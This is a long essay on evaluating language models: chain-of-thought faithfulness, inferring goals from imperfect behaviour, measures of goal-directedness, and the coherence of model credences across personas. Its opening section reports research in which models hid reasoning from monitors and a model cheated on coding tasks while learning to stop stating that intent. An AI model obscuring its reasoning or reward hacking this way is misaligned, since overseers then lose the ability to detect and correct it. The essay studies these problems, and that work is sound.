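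These tests show that a chain of thought can leave out a decisive influence, but not that the written steps do nothing. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but it may not be able to solve a long problem that way. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner et al., 2025) distinguishes these cases and reports that when a task was hard enough to require written steps, models could hide what they were doing only with considerable help. So if a model rarely mentions hints, that is a stronger reason to distrust its explanations of easy choices than its working on hard problems.

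Experimenters can also test directly whether a model relies on its written steps. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then let the model answer. If the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on the missing or altered part. The answers changed much more on some tasks than on others.

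Rewarding good steps can make this problem worse. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks and wrote that it intended to. When they penalised it for writing such thoughts, it learned to cheat without stating the intention. If the grader can see only the written reasoning, training can make that reasoning look better without improving the process that produced it.

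### Judging a process we can only partly see

We can apply some process standards, such as reliabilism, without looking inside the model. Reliabilism requires us to know how often a method gives true answers over a range of questions, and we can count those from the model's output. The generality problem still applies, so the experimenter should choose the range before seeing the results. Otherwise she could make the same model look reliable or unreliable by choosing which questions to count.

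Changing a question slightly can also reveal a bad method behind a right answer. Nina's errors cancel for 48, 37 and 26 but not for 41, 37 and 26. Similarly, a model that solves a problem but fails when someone changes the numbers probably wasn't using a method that works in general. Success on the new version is weaker evidence of a good method, because a bad method may happen to work on both.

An experimenter can apply Rizzo and Whitman's standard by showing a model two of its conflicting answers and asking it to reconsider. The model responds well if it keeps the better-supported answer. The experimenter should sometimes question that answer, because otherwise a model that always drops whichever answer she questions would also seem to respond well.

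Thorstad's standard is harder to apply, because it requires the agent to act for the right reasons. A model might stop reasoning at the best moment because further work was not worthwhile, or because its training happened to favour answers of that length. Its behaviour on a single question would be the same in both cases. Researchers could test whether the stakes affect how long it reasons by varying the importance of equally difficult questions.

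A written chain of thought is most useful as evidence that a model reasoned badly. If a step is invalid and correcting it changes the answer, the model relied on bad reasoning. If every step is valid, the argument is good, which may be all that a user who wanted an argument needs. A user who wants to predict how the model will handle the next problem also needs evidence that the model used that argument to reach its answer.

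## Attributing goals to an agent that pursues them imperfectly

We can work out someone's goal from what she does only if we know how well she pursues it. A chess player who leaves her queen where her opponent can take it may be trying to win and have blundered, or she may be letting a child beat her. Revealed preference theory avoids the problem by assuming that people choose what they prefer. Once we allow for mistakes, any behaviour fits any goal if we assume a suitable pattern of error.

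### Three explanations of one commute

Iris drives to work over a bridge or through a tunnel. A sign at the junction shows which is quicker today, and she always takes the quicker one. The obvious explanation is that she wants to arrive early and chooses well.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that very different explanations fit equally well. They divide an explanation into a reward function, which gives the value the agent places on each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and all of its biases. Here are three explanations of Iris's driving:

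| What Iris values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Arriving early | Always picks the best option by her own values |
| Arriving late | Always picks the worst option by her own values |
| Taking whichever route the sign favours, for its own sake | Always picks the best option by her own values |

The explanation that she wants to arrive late is an instance of a general trick. Suppose planner p turns reward function R into behaviour π. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite. Then

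−p(−R) = p(R) = π,

so a perfectly perverse agent with the opposite goal behaves in exactly the same way.

Watching someone for longer often reveals her goal. If Iris had always taken the bridge, we could have waited for a day when it was slow to find out whether she liked the speed or the view. But we cannot tell by observing her whether she wants to arrive early and chooses well or wants to arrive late and chooses perversely. If a ferry opens, both explanations predict that she will take it whenever it is quickest. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument holds even for an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

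This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to help her. Suppose her journey can take anything from 20 to 40 minutes, and an assistant chooses the route. A 20-minute route is perfect if she wants to be early, but 20 minutes too short if she wants to be late. For any route, the shortfalls under the two goals add up to 20 minutes, so at least one is 10 minutes or more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever the assistant does, its shortfall under some possible reward function is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

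### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. It seems simpler to suppose that Iris wants to arrive early than that she wants to arrive late and always gets it wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, and argue that this preference does not help:

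- Anyone who has an explanation can run it to produce the behaviour. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
- A few extra lines turn a description of the behaviour into the explanation "she values doing exactly this, and does what she values". That explanation is therefore about as short as any can be.
- A few extra lines also reverse the goal and the planner in any explanation. So wanting to arrive late and choosing perversely is about as simple as wanting to arrive early and choosing well.

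The correct explanation of a real person's behaviour is probably longer than the shortest one that fits it, because it has to identify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include the size of this effect for each person and the reason it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, which they support by pointing out that people disagree about what counts as a mistake and that nobody has found a simple way to derive someone's values from her behaviour.

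Program length also depends on the programming language. A designer could create a language in which the correct explanation of Iris is a single character, but only by knowing that explanation first. The argument assumes only that reversing a sign takes little code, which is true in ordinary languages.

### Charity and prediction

People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share what they call normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that we did not learn these assumptions from observation.

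The philosophers Donald Davidson, in 1973, and David Lewis, in 1974, asked how we could interpret a complete stranger, and both relied on a principle of charity. Davidson thought we should interpret people as mostly consistent and mostly right, because if we attribute too many errors to someone, we can no longer tell what her beliefs are about. Lewis thought we should attribute to a person the beliefs and desires that someone with her life history ought to have.

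If we are charitable about Iris's rationality, we can reject the explanation that she wants to arrive late, since it would make every one of her choices a mistake. But the explanation that she values following the sign for its own sake makes her perfectly rational, so to reject it we also need to be charitable about her desires. People with jobs have reasons to arrive on time, but few have any reason to care about obeying a sign.

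The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a different test. He thought we are justified in treating something as having beliefs and goals, which he called taking the intentional stance, when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Suppose we have seen Iris only at this junction. Assuming that she wants to arrive early lets us predict that she will take a new ferry when it is quickest, while assuming that she values only following this sign gives us no prediction about ferries. But this test cannot distinguish an agent from its perverse opposite, because the two behave alike everywhere. If we want to help Iris, and not only predict what she will do, we still need charity to choose between them.

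Charity is harder to apply to a learned agent than to a person. We know roughly what people need, but a language model has no hunger or childhood, so it is less clear what it ought to want. The natural guess is that it wants whatever its training rewarded, but a system can learn a different goal that happened to earn the same rewards.

### Models of error

A program that infers goals from behaviour needs an exact model of how people make mistakes. The most popular model is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

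P(a) = e^(βQ(a)) / [sum of e^(βQ(b)) over all available actions b].

Q(a) is the value the agent expects from action a, and β measures how reliably it picks better actions. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, it comes closer to always choosing the best action. The same formula gave the tea drinker's choices, but here the amount of noise is adjustable. If the quicker route is worth 1 unit more to Iris and she now takes it nine mornings in ten, her β is about 2.2. Requiring β to be positive rules out perverse agents by assumption.

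Under the noisy rationality model, serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, but people also make the same serious mistake repeatedly. Suppose Ben would rather be rested than watch another episode of a series, but he watches one on eight evenings out of ten. An observer starts with equal credence in two hypotheses, that rest is worth 2 units more to Ben than the episode and that it is worth 2 units less. She assumes noisy rationality with β = 1, so Ben should watch 12 per cent of the time on the first hypothesis and 88 per cent on the second. Each evening he watches multiplies the odds in favour of the episode by about 7.4, and each evening he doesn't divides them by the same amount. After ten evenings, the odds are about 160,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong goal, which is less accurate than the even odds she started with.

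Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same effect in simulations. They gave artificial agents a range of biases, such as short-sightedness, excessive optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. The environments included 20 random worlds, each with ten states and 64 possible reward functions. An observer that mistook a systematic bias for noise could end up with worse credences about the agent's reward function than it started with. An observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noise.

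A biased agent can reveal more about its goals than a rational one if the observer knows the bias. In one example, a rational driver merges and stays in lane however much he likes speed, because that is the best plan either way. A short-sighted driver mistakenly starts to overtake if he likes speed and stays in lane if he doesn't, so an observer who knows he is short-sighted can infer his preference from what he does.

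Chan and colleagues used simulated agents because a real person's reward function cannot be observed to check the answer. Inferring it from behaviour would require assuming an error model first. Their results therefore show how much harm a wrong model can do, but not which model is right for people. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accept that the standard models are all wrong for people and derive how far behaviour can depart from each model before using that model leads to faulty conclusions about the reward function.

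### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Dennett's test can be turned into a number. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. An agent scores highly for a goal if the assumption that it pursues that goal predicts its behaviour much better than random guessing does. We can calculate the score for Iris, who takes the quicker route nine mornings in ten:

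1. Choose the decision to explain and the outcome that the goal concerns. Here these are her route and whether it was the quicker one.
2. Choose a utility function over that outcome, such as 1 for the quicker route and 0 for the slower.
3. For each average utility she could achieve, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This assumes nothing about her except how successful she is. For a single decision, it is noisy rationality with some value of β.
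4. Find the value of β that best predicts what she does. Here it is the one that gives the quicker route a 90 per cent chance.
5. Score that prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to her actual choices, and subtract the score of a random guess.

For an agent that makes a series of decisions, the formula is

MEG(π, U) = max over β of E[sum over decisions of (log π_β(d | s) − log(1/k))].

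Here π is the agent's behaviour, U is the utility function, and π_β is the noisily rational behaviour for U. In situation s, the agent picks option d from k options, and E is the average over what it actually does. The general definition uses the set of most random behaviours from step 3. This reduces to a choice of β if the agent can see the full state of its environment.

With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits. Iris's score is

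0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − log₂ 0.5 = −0.47 + 1 = 0.53.

| Share of choices that are the better option | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 |
| 0% | 1 |

The last row, perhaps surprisingly, gives the full score to an agent that never picks the better option, because its behaviour is as unlikely to be an accident as that of an agent that always picks it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that we could make the score negative for agents that do worse than chance. That would be sensible if we want to know what the agent is trying to achieve, but it adds an assumption of charity, that agents do not systematically act against their own goals.

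The score does not change if we measure utility on a different scale, and it is always zero for an outcome that the agent cannot affect. Scores add up over decisions, so someone who makes ten unrelated choices as reliably as Iris would score 5.3 bits, and so we can compare two agents' scores only if they face the same decisions.

A score also depends on how difficult the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid where an agent must reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, even the best possible agent got a lower score. More ways of behaving led to success, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the goal.

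### When nobody knows the goal

If we don't know what an agent wants, we can calculate its score for every utility function in some set and take the highest. For an outcome with two possibilities, such as whether a mouse gets the cheese, we need to try only three utility functions, because the mouse can prefer cheese, prefer no cheese or be indifferent. For complicated outcomes, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust it to predict the behaviour as well as possible. This search may miss the best function, so it gives only a lower bound on the score.

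The best-fitting goal can also be narrower than the agent's real goal. When the grid had several goal squares, the agent went to the nearest one, so a utility function that valued only the nearest squares predicted its behaviour better than the reward it was maximising.

The set of utility functions must also exclude those that value the agent's own actions. Otherwise any agent that never varies its behaviour gets a perfect score, because it can be described as valuing that behaviour for its own sake, just as Iris might value following the sign for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against scoring a language model for goals about the text it writes. Someone has to decide which outcomes the agent might care about, and if she leaves out the one it does care about, its score may be misleadingly low.

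Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to avoid naming a goal at all. They compare how likely a way of behaving is to arise in two lotteries. One draws a reward function at random and then picks a way of behaving that is nearly best for it, and the other simply draws a way of behaving at random:

G(π) = P(π | drawn through a reward function) / P(π | drawn directly).

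They estimate this ratio by training a classifier on equal numbers of behaviours from each lottery. If the classifier assigns a probability of 80 per cent to a behaviour having come through a reward function, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In small random worlds, the most useful clue was whether the agent stayed in place, which agents with a goal did less often.

Xu and Rivera then adapted the idea to the language model LLaMA-2-7B. They trained one version on feedback about every token, or piece of text, and another on feedback about only one token in each sequence, which they take to be more like pursuing a distant goal. A classifier could use the versions' internal activity to tell them apart, even when it had been trained on a different set of mathematics problems. This is good evidence that the kind of feedback has a detectable effect on the model's internal activity. Whether that effect reflects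 goal-directedness depends on whether sparse feedback makes a language model pursue goals more, which the experiment assumes.

### Unwilling or unable

All these measures give a low score to someone who tries hard and fails. If Iris wants to arrive early but can't read the sign without her glasses, she will look no more goal-directed than someone who picks a route at random. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare an agent with the best it could do given its own abilities:

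GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of its abilities, however poor they are, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

One study tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were 5 to 10 centimetres tall, and the model could measure each as often as it liked, but a single measurement was typically off by about a tenth of the block's height. Averaging 16 measurements of an 8-centimetre block would cut the typical error from 0.8 to 0.2 centimetres.

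To find out what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues first asked it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated an agent that made errors of the same size on every block and stacked the two that seemed tallest. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated agent's towers average 17.5, and the model's own towers average 17. The model's score is then (17 − 15)/(17.5 − 15) = 0.8. They used the same approach for three other tasks, which were dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, building those towers despite random disruptions, and a combination of all the tasks. Each model attempted each task 30 times with each number of blocks.

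Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full scores. When Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its performance improved but stayed well below the level its abilities allowed.

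The scores measured how well each model used its abilities, rather than whether it succeeded. No model built the equal towers perfectly when there were disruptions, yet two models scored very highly because they did as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were excellent at building a specified arrangement but did no better than the others when they also had to choose the arrangement, so their scores were lower. The models' ranking was roughly the same on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait. However, all the tasks involved blocks, and the models date from early 2025 or before.

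The method assumes that the models knew how to combine the parts of a task. Everitt and colleagues read the records and found that the models nearly always did. They also ruled out the longer text of the larger tasks as the cause of the decline, but they cannot rule out a competing goal. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish promptly, just as Iris might want to arrive early but dislike tunnels. A low score therefore shows that a model could have pursued the stated goal better, but not that it lacked goals.

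### Mistaken about the world

An agent can also fail because it has false beliefs about its surroundings. If the sign is broken and Iris believes it, she may take the slower road while trying as hard as ever to arrive early. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes by examining a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour.

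In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had to walk through a maze, one step at a time, to a goal square. The mazes were square grids with sides of 7 to 15 squares, and the model received the whole map as text. It took the best available step 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on accidental features such as the direction of the goal.

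The model was easier to distract with a key. When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model collected it and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong steps were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. Testing only for the stated goal would have made these steps look like random error.

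To reconstruct the model's picture of the maze, Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network, known as a probe, to predict what was on each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was right about 70 per cent of the time. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their real positions, but it was less reliable about walls. They then worked out the best steps on the reconstructed map, and on average 82.5 per cent of the model's steps were among them. Of the steps that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9 per cent were right on the reconstructed map.

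The researchers interpret this as evidence that many of the model's failures came from an imprecise representation of the maze and not from a lack of goal-directedness. That is plausible, but the figures support it less than they seem to. There are only four possible steps, so even an unrelated map would make some wrong steps look right, and the 57.9 per cent should be compared with the rate for such a map. If the model had been acting on the reconstructed map, its steps should also have fitted that map better than they fitted the real maze, but overall they fitted it slightly worse. The fit improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but allowing more positions makes any step easier to justify.

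Directly changing the model's internal activity changed its steps only when the intervention altered every layer of the network at once. The experiments therefore don't yet show that the model uses the representation that the probe reads.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure could reveal an objective fact about an agent's goals. Their main argument is that many descriptions of a goal can fit what an agent has done, and we can always add more detail to a description. A mouse that runs towards a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or anything that will stop it being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now, or to keep other mice from having it.

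They also argue that we cannot determine an agent's goal by looking inside it. Different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, and a goal may depend partly on the world outside. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. This is limited evidence, since the networks were tiny and a different method might have succeeded. Arghal and colleagues' probe read a network's activity during a task, which may be more informative than its weights.

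Attributing goals is harder still when agents respond to each other. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may run the wrong way to mislead the other. To tell whether it is doing this or just has a poor sense of smell, we have to model what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a system fits a chosen model, not a property of the system alone. The best reply is that this is true but doesn't make the score subjective. A car's speed depends on what we measure it against, but once we choose the road, everyone with a working instrument gets the same answer. Likewise, once we specify the decisions, outcomes and possible goals, how well a goal predicts an agent's behaviour is a matter of fact. MacDermott and colleagues similarly describe their score as the evidence that a particular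 set of variables provides.

Experiments can also answer many of the questions about detail. If we replace the cheddar with brie and the mouse still runs to it, the mouse was not after cheddar in particular. Some descriptions will always remain untested, but that is true of any scientific claim that goes beyond the data. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that the measures are useful when researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

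The reply is weaker against the perverse version of Iris. No further experiment will distinguish her from the ordinary Iris, so if there is a fact about which goal she has, it must depend on something other than her behaviour.

### What an imperfect agent must know

Behaviour can also reveal how well an agent understands its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that we can give goals to, such as a robot that follows instructions. They assume only that for every goal with at most n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, and not that its preferences obey any axioms. They call δ the failure rate, so an agent with a δ of 0.1 succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as a perfect one.

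Anyone who can see how a competent but imperfect agent responds to different goals can provably work out how its environment behaves. For example, suppose a door opens with some unknown probability each time a robot pushes it. We tell the robot to press a red button and then try for more than 30 openings in its next 100 pushes, or press a blue button and then try for 30 or fewer. A competent robot will press red if the door usually opens more than 30 times in 100 pushes. We then repeat this with other numbers in place of 30, and we can estimate roughly how often the door opens from the number at which the robot switches buttons.

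The robot may press the wrong button when the two results are almost equally likely, so the estimate is not exact. If P is the true probability, the error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error in the estimated probability is at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and about 0.03 if it can handle 501. An agent that succeeds only half as often as a perfect one can also reveal the probability to within 0.03, but it must be able to handle goals of 901 steps. So even a rather unreliable agent must have learned a good deal about its environment if it can pursue long goals. By contrast, the choices of an agent that plans only one step ahead provably reveal nothing about these probabilities, even if it makes them perfectly.

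Richens and colleagues tested the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates an assumption of the proof. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

The proof covers only environments the agent can fully observe. It shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Richens and colleagues describe a variant for agents with false beliefs. If an agent's success rate is nearly the best possible according to its own picture of the world, the same method recovers that picture, even if it is inaccurate.

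Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains, because the method requires us to know which goals the agent is pursuing. If the robot secretly wanted to fail at everything we asked and was good at failing, it would press the wrong button every time, and we would form a false belief about the door. By contrast, methods that infer goals usually require us to know how the agent's environment works and how the agent makes mistakes.

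## Which outputs of a language model should cohere

A person who has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain is incoherent, but two people can disagree about the weather without either being incoherent. Suppose a language model assigns probability 0.6 to rain in one conversation and 0.6 to no rain in another. If both answers express one agent's credences, that agent is incoherent. If they come from two speakers, each may be coherent, since the first may have credence 0.4 in no rain and the second 0.4 in rain. An observer can identify incoherence without judging the evidence for the attitudes involved, but she needs to know that they belong to the same agent.

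The two conversations may have contained different evidence. If one user mentioned dark clouds and the other a clear forecast, a sensible agent could give both answers. If neither user mentioned the weather, an experimenter can ask both questions in both conversations. Answers of 0.6 and 0.4 in the first and 0.4 and 0.6 in the second would suggest two coherent speakers, while answers of 0.6 to both questions in each conversation would suggest incoherence.

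A model that can see the probability it gave for rain may calculate the probability of no rain by subtracting from 1, so the experimenter should copy each conversation and ask each copy only one question, which she can't do with people. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model's memory is easy to reset, so that every test begins from the same state. If one copy gives 0.6 to rain and another gives 0.6 to no rain, we can attribute the inconsistency to two different speakers only if we suppose that the question itself changes who answers.

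Anyone who pays for the model's bets should care about the conflict in either case. A company whose model buys both tickets loses money whatever the weather, even if the model buys them in different conversations. A couple with a joint bank account could lose money the same way, even if each partner's credences were coherent.

### What to count as the agent

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists the four candidates that Chalmers considers: the model, the hardware running it, a virtual instance of it, and the conversation thread. The hardware matters little for coherence, since moving a conversation to another machine need not change any answer. The useful units to test for coherence are the trained weights, a fixed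 role, a single conversation and a single sample.

A model's weights are the obvious thing to hold to a standard of coherence because they are the same in every conversation, but they can produce an optimist or a pessimist depending on the instructions. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes the simulator (the model and the machinery that draws text from it) from the characters it produces. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) similarly argues that AI models, unlike people, have no unique character. We can test the weights by comparing answers from many kinds of conversation. If the answers conflict, the weights don't determine a single set of credences or preferences, which matters to a developer who wants every user to get the same answer. The conflict doesn't show that any one character is incoherent, because different characters may have given the conflicting answers.

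Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, such as a forecaster assessing the weather, and testing coherence only within that role. He doubts that probabilities given in different roles have to agree. Incoherent answers within a role show that the model doesn't play it consistently. The model may be playing several different forecasters rather than a single incoherent one, because the description fits many people. For example, it might play a cautious forecaster in one conversation and a bold one in the next. A more detailed description makes this less likely.

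Within a conversation, a model can read what it has already said, much as a person can remember it. In a comment on pauldfr's Substack, the philosopher Simon Goldstein suggests that much talk of personas comes from a misguided search for one set of beliefs and desires for the whole model. He would assign beliefs and desires to individual agents, roughly one per conversation. On this view, a model that contradicts itself within a conversation is incoherent, unless it learned something in between or the user asked it to change character. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that consistency between conversations would matter more for a model with lasting memory.

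A sample is one text drawn at random from those the model could have produced. In one sample we can look only for conflicts within the text, such as a forecast that gives both rain and dry weather a 60 per cent chance. That forecast is faulty, but we need more samples to tell whether the conflict was a slip.

Dung and Thormann (2026) compare accounts of AI deception as role-play and leave open whether mental states belong to instances of a model, to threads or to something else. An experimenter can also leave this question open if she reports what she held fixed and draws no conclusion about any unit larger than the one she tested.

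### Three coherent personas and one cycle

Suppose a model begins each conversation by adopting one of three personas, each equally likely, and keeps it to the end. The personas rank three options differently:

| Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |

Each persona is perfectly coherent, but over many conversations the model chooses A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three, and C over A two times in three. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern in voting.

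Repeating each question distinguishes a noisy chooser from one with cyclic preferences only if the same agent answers every time. Here, repetition would make the cycle look more and more certain, although no persona has cyclic preferences. A better test is to ask all three questions in one conversation. If the persona persists, the answers never form a cycle. If the experimenter asks each question in a new conversation, they form one a third of the time:

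(2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 8/27 + 1/27 = 1/3.

She can sometimes rule out coherent personas even if she has only the overall frequencies. No ranking can agree with all three of the choices A over B, B over C and C over A, so each persona makes at most two of them. So the three frequencies can't add up to more than 2, whatever the mixture of personas. In this example they add up to exactly 2. If the model made each choice 75 per cent of the time, the total would be 2.25, and no mixture of coherent personas that was the same for every question could explain it.

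Credences work differently, because an average of coherent credences is always coherent. If every persona's credences in rain and no rain sum to 1, the averages do too. So if a model's credences over many conversations average 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain, either some of its personas are incoherent or the question affects which persona answers. The single pair of answers from two conversations did not support this conclusion.

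A trader can money-pump a model's owner even if each of the model's personas is coherent. Suppose the owner has B. The trader offers A in exchange for B and a small fee, starting a new conversation each time the model refuses. He then offers C for A, and B for C, on the same terms. Each swap takes one and a half conversations on average, so after four or five conversations the owner typically has B again and has paid three fees. Making the model use the same persona in every conversation would prevent this, whichever persona it was.

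### Whether a language model has beliefs

Norms of coherence apply to beliefs and preferences, and it is not obvious that a language model has either. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, while a toaster is arational because the norms don't apply to it. They grant that a model's internal states can represent the world, and ask whether any of those states are beliefs:

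- A belief is defective if it is false. Other representations need not be. There is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't.
- Whether a model's internal state is defective depends on what that state is supposed to achieve, which depends on the model's training.
- A model trained only to predict text is supposed to match the text. If a false but simple picture of the world helped it do so, the picture would not be defective. Such a model therefore has no beliefs.
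- Further training that rewards truthful answers gives the model's internal states the additional aim of being true, so they can be beliefs. Choosing training text for its truth, or connecting the model to a camera, might also do this.

A model that aims at truth is then subject to the accuracy argument for coherence, just as people are.

To measure how strongly a model believes a proposition p, Hofweber and colleagues look at the probabilities of its possible replies to "Is it the case that p?":

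cr(p) = probability of assent / (probability of assent + probability of dissent).

Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in a claim as its chance of agreeing divided by its chance of either agreeing or disagreeing. If a model has a 45 per cent chance of agreeing that it will rain, a 30 per cent chance of disagreeing and a 25 per cent chance of avoiding the question, its credence in rain is 0.45/0.75 = 0.6. Its credence in no rain doesn't have to be 0.4, so the model can be incoherent. However, the definition can give the same result for one unsure speaker and a mixture of confident ones. If six personas in ten were certain of rain and four were certain of dry weather, the model's credence in rain would also be 0.6, even though none of the personas has that credence. Hofweber and colleagues add that their method won't work for models that can lie.

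Their argument is weakest where it moves from human feedback to truth. They acknowledge that people reward answers that seem true to them, which may not be close enough to rewarding true answers. They also admit that a contradiction is hard to interpret. A model fine-tuned for truthfulness has also learned to match a large body of inconsistent text, so when it contradicts itself, it may be reasoning badly or accurately imitating that text. In a later experiment, they found that a model's probabilities reflected how incoherent its training text was. They think this largely supports the idea that rational norms affect models, but a model that only imitated its training text would show the same pattern.

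Herrmann and Levinstein deny that we can infer what a model does from what its training rewards. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction, but people still keep track of the truth about many things because it is useful. A model might likewise keep track of the truth because that helps it predict text. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that a useful state isn't a belief unless it is defective when false. The dispute is partly about what "belief" means, but it affects whether we may call a model trained only on text irrational.

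Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the model. Their reason is that we can't offer a model a dollar for an honest forecast and expect it to care, whereas we can examine and alter its internal activity. They also thought that models showed too little behaviour to interpret, which is less true of models that act in mazes and stack blocks. They propose four conditions for an internal representation to count as belief-like, and a representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

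- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things the model should know.
- Coherence: it fits together across logically related statements, and doesn't change when we reword a statement without changing its meaning.
- Uniformity: we can read it the same way whether the statement is about cities or numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it to decide what to write. If researchers alter it so that it marks a true statement as false, the model's answers should get worse.

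They need all four because other properties can be mistaken for truth. In earlier work, they tested probes that other researchers had trained to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had apparently detected something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences. Positive and negative statements about cities also seem to need different readings, which is weak evidence against uniformity.

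Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief don't require an internal representation, but they defend the requirement as a practical one for systems whose insides are easier to study than their behaviour. Making coherence a condition of belief complicates its use as a norm. If a model's answers conflict badly enough, it may have no beliefs, and then it can't be irrational for having incoherent ones. But the conditions for belief are matters of degree, so a model can be coherent enough to have beliefs and still deserve criticism for its remaining incoherence.

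### Desires, characters and forecasts

Similar questions arise about a model's preferences. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. They treat Dennett's intentional stance as a theory of what it is to have a mind. On this view, a chatbot wants to help its user if that desire explains what it does across a conversation. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe the view in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* and note that not all philosophers accept it. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, require internal representations and robust dispositions to act. A model whose choices change whenever someone rephrases the question would have trouble meeting the second requirement. Interpretationists would also have trouble attributing preferences to it, since no stable desire would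 explain its choices.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* raises another objection, that we should not ascribe beliefs or goals to a chatbot, although a character it plays can appear to have them. A novelist can invent an incoherent character without being incoherent herself. But the paper concedes that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look moot when the system can send emails or otherwise affect the world.

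A language model's forecasts can be faulty whether or not the model has beliefs. A printed weather table that gives a 60 per cent chance of rain and a 60 per cent chance of dry weather for the same day is defective, though nobody thinks the table has beliefs. Someone who relies on a model's forecasts can object to the same conflict in them. Calling the model irrational also requires showing that the numbers express its credences.

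### Role, wording and order

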